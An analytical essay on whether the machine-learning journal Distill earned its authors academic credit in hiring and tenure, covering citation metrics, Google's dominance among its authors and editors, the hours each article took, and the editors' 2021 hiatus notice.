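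The same commenter said that many computer science hiring committees unofficially make a first cut by looking up candidates' h-indexes on Google Scholar, and thought this applied more to hiring than to tenure. If committees do this, a Distill article could help a candidate at that stage even if nobody on the committee had heard of the journal. For example, a candidate whose papers have 9, 7, 6, 5 and 2 citations has an h-index of 4, and adding a Distill article with 23 citations raises it to 5. If the paper with 5 citations had only 4, the index would stay at 4.

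*Throwback Thursday*, an essay on the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel's website, gives a longer list of what faculty hiring committees consider: how many papers applicants have published and where, the papers' quality, letters of recommendation, citation counts and the h-index. The letters could have helped a Distill author, because a referee who admired the article could explain it to a committee that didn't know the journal. The essay also criticizes the de facto ranking of computer science departments for using only paper acceptances. That ranking, CSRankings, counts papers at selected conferences, so a professor's Distill article didn't improve the department's position.

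The most pessimistic forecaster wrote that universities, at least in Europe, evaluate researchers by their Web of Science record, so nobody in public research would let students or postdocs publish in a journal that it didn't index. "Nobody" was surely too strong, but Distill seems never to have been in Web of Science, and a university that relied strictly on that record would have given Distill articles no credit, however good they were.

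This commenter also suggested that Distill first publish work by researchers in industry, who depend less on a journal's impact factor, and then use the resulting score to attract academics. Academics who need an impact factor would otherwise stay away for about two years, until the new journal had a meaningful one.

A junior faculty member in machine learning objected instead to the time an article would take. This person called the articles gorgeous and expected them to be invaluable for teaching, but would discourage students from writing one unless they already had the web skills and were keen to use them. Someone else replied that the time per publication was reasonable, since researchers have to digest and synthesise ideas anyway.

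Olah reported that he and his colleagues had held 80 conversations about Distill in three weeks, mostly with academic researchers, and that the response had been extremely positive. He mentioned enthusiastic faculty at Stanford, Berkeley, Toronto and Montreal. There is no reason to doubt him, but the junior faculty member liked the journal too, and liking a journal is much easier than advising a student to spend months on an article for it.

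### Was Distill a Google house journal?

Industry researchers did come first, and this caused a problem that the commenter had not foreseen. In The Scholarly Kitchen in June 2018, Anderson traced 21 of 26 author credits to Google employees. Sixteen of those credits belonged to people at Google Brain, three to people at Google Cloud and two to people elsewhere in the company. Of the other five, one belonged to Nielsen, who advised the journal, and four belonged to people who neither worked at Google nor helped to run Distill.

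The twelve credits that belonged to editors went to three people, all at Google Brain. Olah had six, Carter had five, and Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after his article came out, had one. Google employees also held nine of the other 14 credits.

This would have mattered to a committee because members who don't have time to read a candidate's article may take a journal's acceptance as a sign that disinterested experts approved of it. The acceptance is weaker evidence if the experts might be the author's colleagues. Outside authors would face the same suspicion, even though they had no friends among the editors.

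Carter and Olah had announced Distill as independent, but Anderson could find no taxpayer number or similar filing for the Distill Working Group. He emailed the editors and an adviser, and none of them replied. A blogger who admired the journal had called it "Google Distill". A year before Anderson, Rosenthal, who also admired the journal, had found nothing on its site about its funding. He presumed that Google and Y Combinator were paying at least part of the cost, which he thought could raise issues of editorial independence.

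When a reader pointed out to Anderson that IBM and Bell Labs had published house journals for decades, he replied that those journals carried the company's name. He suspected that Google was keeping quiet because a publisher has legal liabilities that an internet platform avoids. That is possible, but his evidence would look the same if a few Google researchers had started a journal in their spare time and never set up a legal entity for it.

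Downes dismissed the criticism as typical of a blog that he considered largely an advocate for publishing companies. Anderson did come from publishing, but that doesn't make his author counts wrong, and Downes did not dispute them.

The editors' main safeguard was to hand their own papers to an arm's-length acting editor, but they chose that person themselves, and the rules didn't require someone from outside Google. Distill also required editors to disclose prior relationships with authors, which the editors considered inevitable in such a small field. The public reviews were probably a better safeguard, because a doubtful committee member could read what the reviewers had asked for and how the authors had responded. But committees often save time by going by the journal's name instead.

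By 2021 the editors were defending their own articles more openly. They wrote in the hiatus notice that few people were interested in making this kind of article, so editors wrote a good share of them, and that some authors had become editors only later. They added that each article took an immense amount of work. To avoid looking corrupt, they had held back several editors' articles that they thought readers would have valued. They suggested that a structure that made a public good look like corruption was perhaps not such a good one.

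This is a fair defence of the articles, but it doesn't help with academic credit. Even when an editor's article is excellent, a committee can learn very little from its acceptance by the editor's own journal.

Editors faced a similar problem when they helped other authors. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the authors offered co-authorship. Accepting added to the number of articles by editors, which critics already thought too high. An editor who declined got no credit for tens of hours spent explaining things, even though the founders had started the journal because such work earned researchers no credit.

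### What the editors concluded

Distill's founders thought a journal could supply the missing credit. After four years, its editors wrote in the hiatus notice that they "no longer believe this theory of impact" and gave two reasons.

First, they did not think a journal like Distill changed many institutions' minds. The more liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared and whatever it looked like, and Distill did not persuade the more conservative ones. Second, they had come to think that authors were held back mainly by the effort and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills that the articles needed, rather than by the lack of a venue.

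Olah was more precise about the first point in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, the podcast interview released a month later. He said only "a pretty small group" of institutions was in the middle, where a journal made a big difference.

As a made-up example, suppose a candidate applies to 20 departments. Nine would give credit for a good explanation on any website, nine would ignore it even in Distill, and two would count it only if a journal had reviewed it. Distill's journal status could then affect only two applications. That is a small benefit for the exhausting work volunteers do to run a journal, but it might matter a lot to the candidate.

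Olah and his colleagues also wrote about institutions as if each had a single opinion. A committee has several members, and the committee member who wrote in 2017 expected to have to persuade the others. Such an advocate could point out that a journal had reviewed the article, even if that alone would not have convinced anybody. So there may be more committees in the middle than institutions with middling policies.

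### The hours

The editors' second reason is easier to check, because it depends less on what happens in committee meetings. On some early articles, the editors spent more than 50 hours on top of the author's 100 or more, an effort they compared to writing a short article themselves. In 2018, Distill's editors reported spending 20 to 80 hours per article. At that rate, a dozen articles would take 240 to 960 hours, or 6 to 24 full working weeks.

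In the 2017 discussion, one sceptic said that most machine learning researchers wrote badly and that the editors were unlikely to reorganise papers that needed it. The editors did so for a while, and in 2021 they gave this work as one cause of their burnout.

Even if a committee gave a Distill article as much credit as a conference paper, its author would get less credit per hour if the article took longer to write. Greydanus estimated that it takes twice as long, which would halve the credit per hour. Olah spoke in the interview of a tutorial that takes five times the effort of a typical paper, which would cut it to a fifth. To make up the difference, a committee would have to count one article as two papers, or as five, and hardly any committee would do that for work in a new journal.

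This calculation covers only formal credit. A popular article can also bring its author readers, invitations and job offers from companies, and some people enjoy the work. Greydanus deleted his whole draft and started again about twice, and found the process frustrating and sometimes painful. He still recommended it, because it makes people better researchers and because he took a lot of satisfaction in making the diagrams beautiful. He didn't mention hiring or promotion.

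Olah came to believe that nearly everyone who did this work had a strong inner motivation, and that no realistic career reward would draw in many others. Greydanus's account is consistent with this, but it would be equally consistent with committees ignoring Distill articles, since people who needed credit would then have stayed away and only enthusiasts would have written for it. It is therefore impossible to tell from the authors' motives whether effort or lack of credit was the bigger obstacle.

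### How much did the editors know?

The editors had worked with authors for five years and must have heard a lot about how employers reacted. Their conclusion is more believable because it went against a project to which they had given much of their free time. But they were burnt out and had other reasons to stop, and they published no survey, list of institutions or tenure cases. Of the four people who drafted the notice, Olah had no degree and had worked at industry laboratories for as long as Distill had existed, and Greydanus had published in Distill himself.

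The editors can't have seen many tenure decisions by the time they announced the hiatus. In the United States, an assistant professor usually comes up for tenure in about the sixth year, so someone who started in the autumn of 2016, when the first Distill articles appeared, would typically still have been waiting for a decision. The editors could have known more about hiring, where decisions come sooner.

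Distill's founders had wanted to help researchers whose careers depended on academic credit, but by mid-2018 four-fifths of the author credits belonged to Google employees. This made the early articles a poor test of whether publishing in Distill would earn that credit. If few academic job candidates wrote for Distill, few committees ever had to decide whether to count an article in it.

The argument is also partly circular. If a liberal institution is one that takes good work seriously regardless of venue, then liberal institutions took good Distill articles seriously by definition. The substantive claim is that few institutions were in the middle, and neither the notice nor the interview gives a number. That claim is an opinion, though a plausible one and probably the best informed available.

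### One author's career

Andreas Madsen is an example of a researcher with both a Distill article and papers at leading machine learning conferences. ML Anthology lists three publications for him: *Visualizing Memorization in RNNs*, which he published alone in Distill in 2019; a 2020 ICLR paper with one co-author; and a 2024 ICML paper with two co-authors.

In June 2019, he appeared on the Practical AI podcast episode *Visualizing and understanding RNNs*, where the hosts introduced him as a freelance engineer and Distill author. They also discussed his move from web development to AI research. So the article brought him some attention and came before his papers at the big conferences. It may have led to opportunities for him, or he may have been a capable researcher who would have published those papers anyway. Neither record includes a decision by a hiring or tenure committee.

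Madsen's background supports the editors' point about skills. He already knew web development, unlike the junior faculty member who would have discouraged students from writing for Distill, so the article would have taken him less effort than it would have taken most researchers.

### After the hiatus

Oderinwale disagreed in 2025 that incentives matter less than effort. She argued that academics are often too busy for anything that doesn't advance their careers, and that unless this changes, projects like Distill will mainly attract people from outside academia. She also wants reusable templates and diagrams to reduce the work involved. Like the editors, she offers no committee decisions as evidence, but her prediction is consistent with Anderson's count of authors.

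Distill's editors still seem to have taken incentives seriously. In *Living Papers*, Heer, Conlen and colleagues describe a tool for writing interactive articles, which they designed after talking to other toolmakers and researchers for a year. They report that Distill's editors stressed the need to fit in with existing incentives. This doesn't contradict the hiatus notice, since incentives can matter without being the main obstacle.

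Heer and colleagues responded by adding PDF output to their tool. It turns one source file into both an interactive web page and a conventional paper, with still images in place of the interactive figures. The author can put the page online and submit the PDF to a conference whose name any committee will recognise, a practice that Distill's dual submission policy had discouraged. Authors don't have to prepare a second version, but they still have to design the interactive figures.
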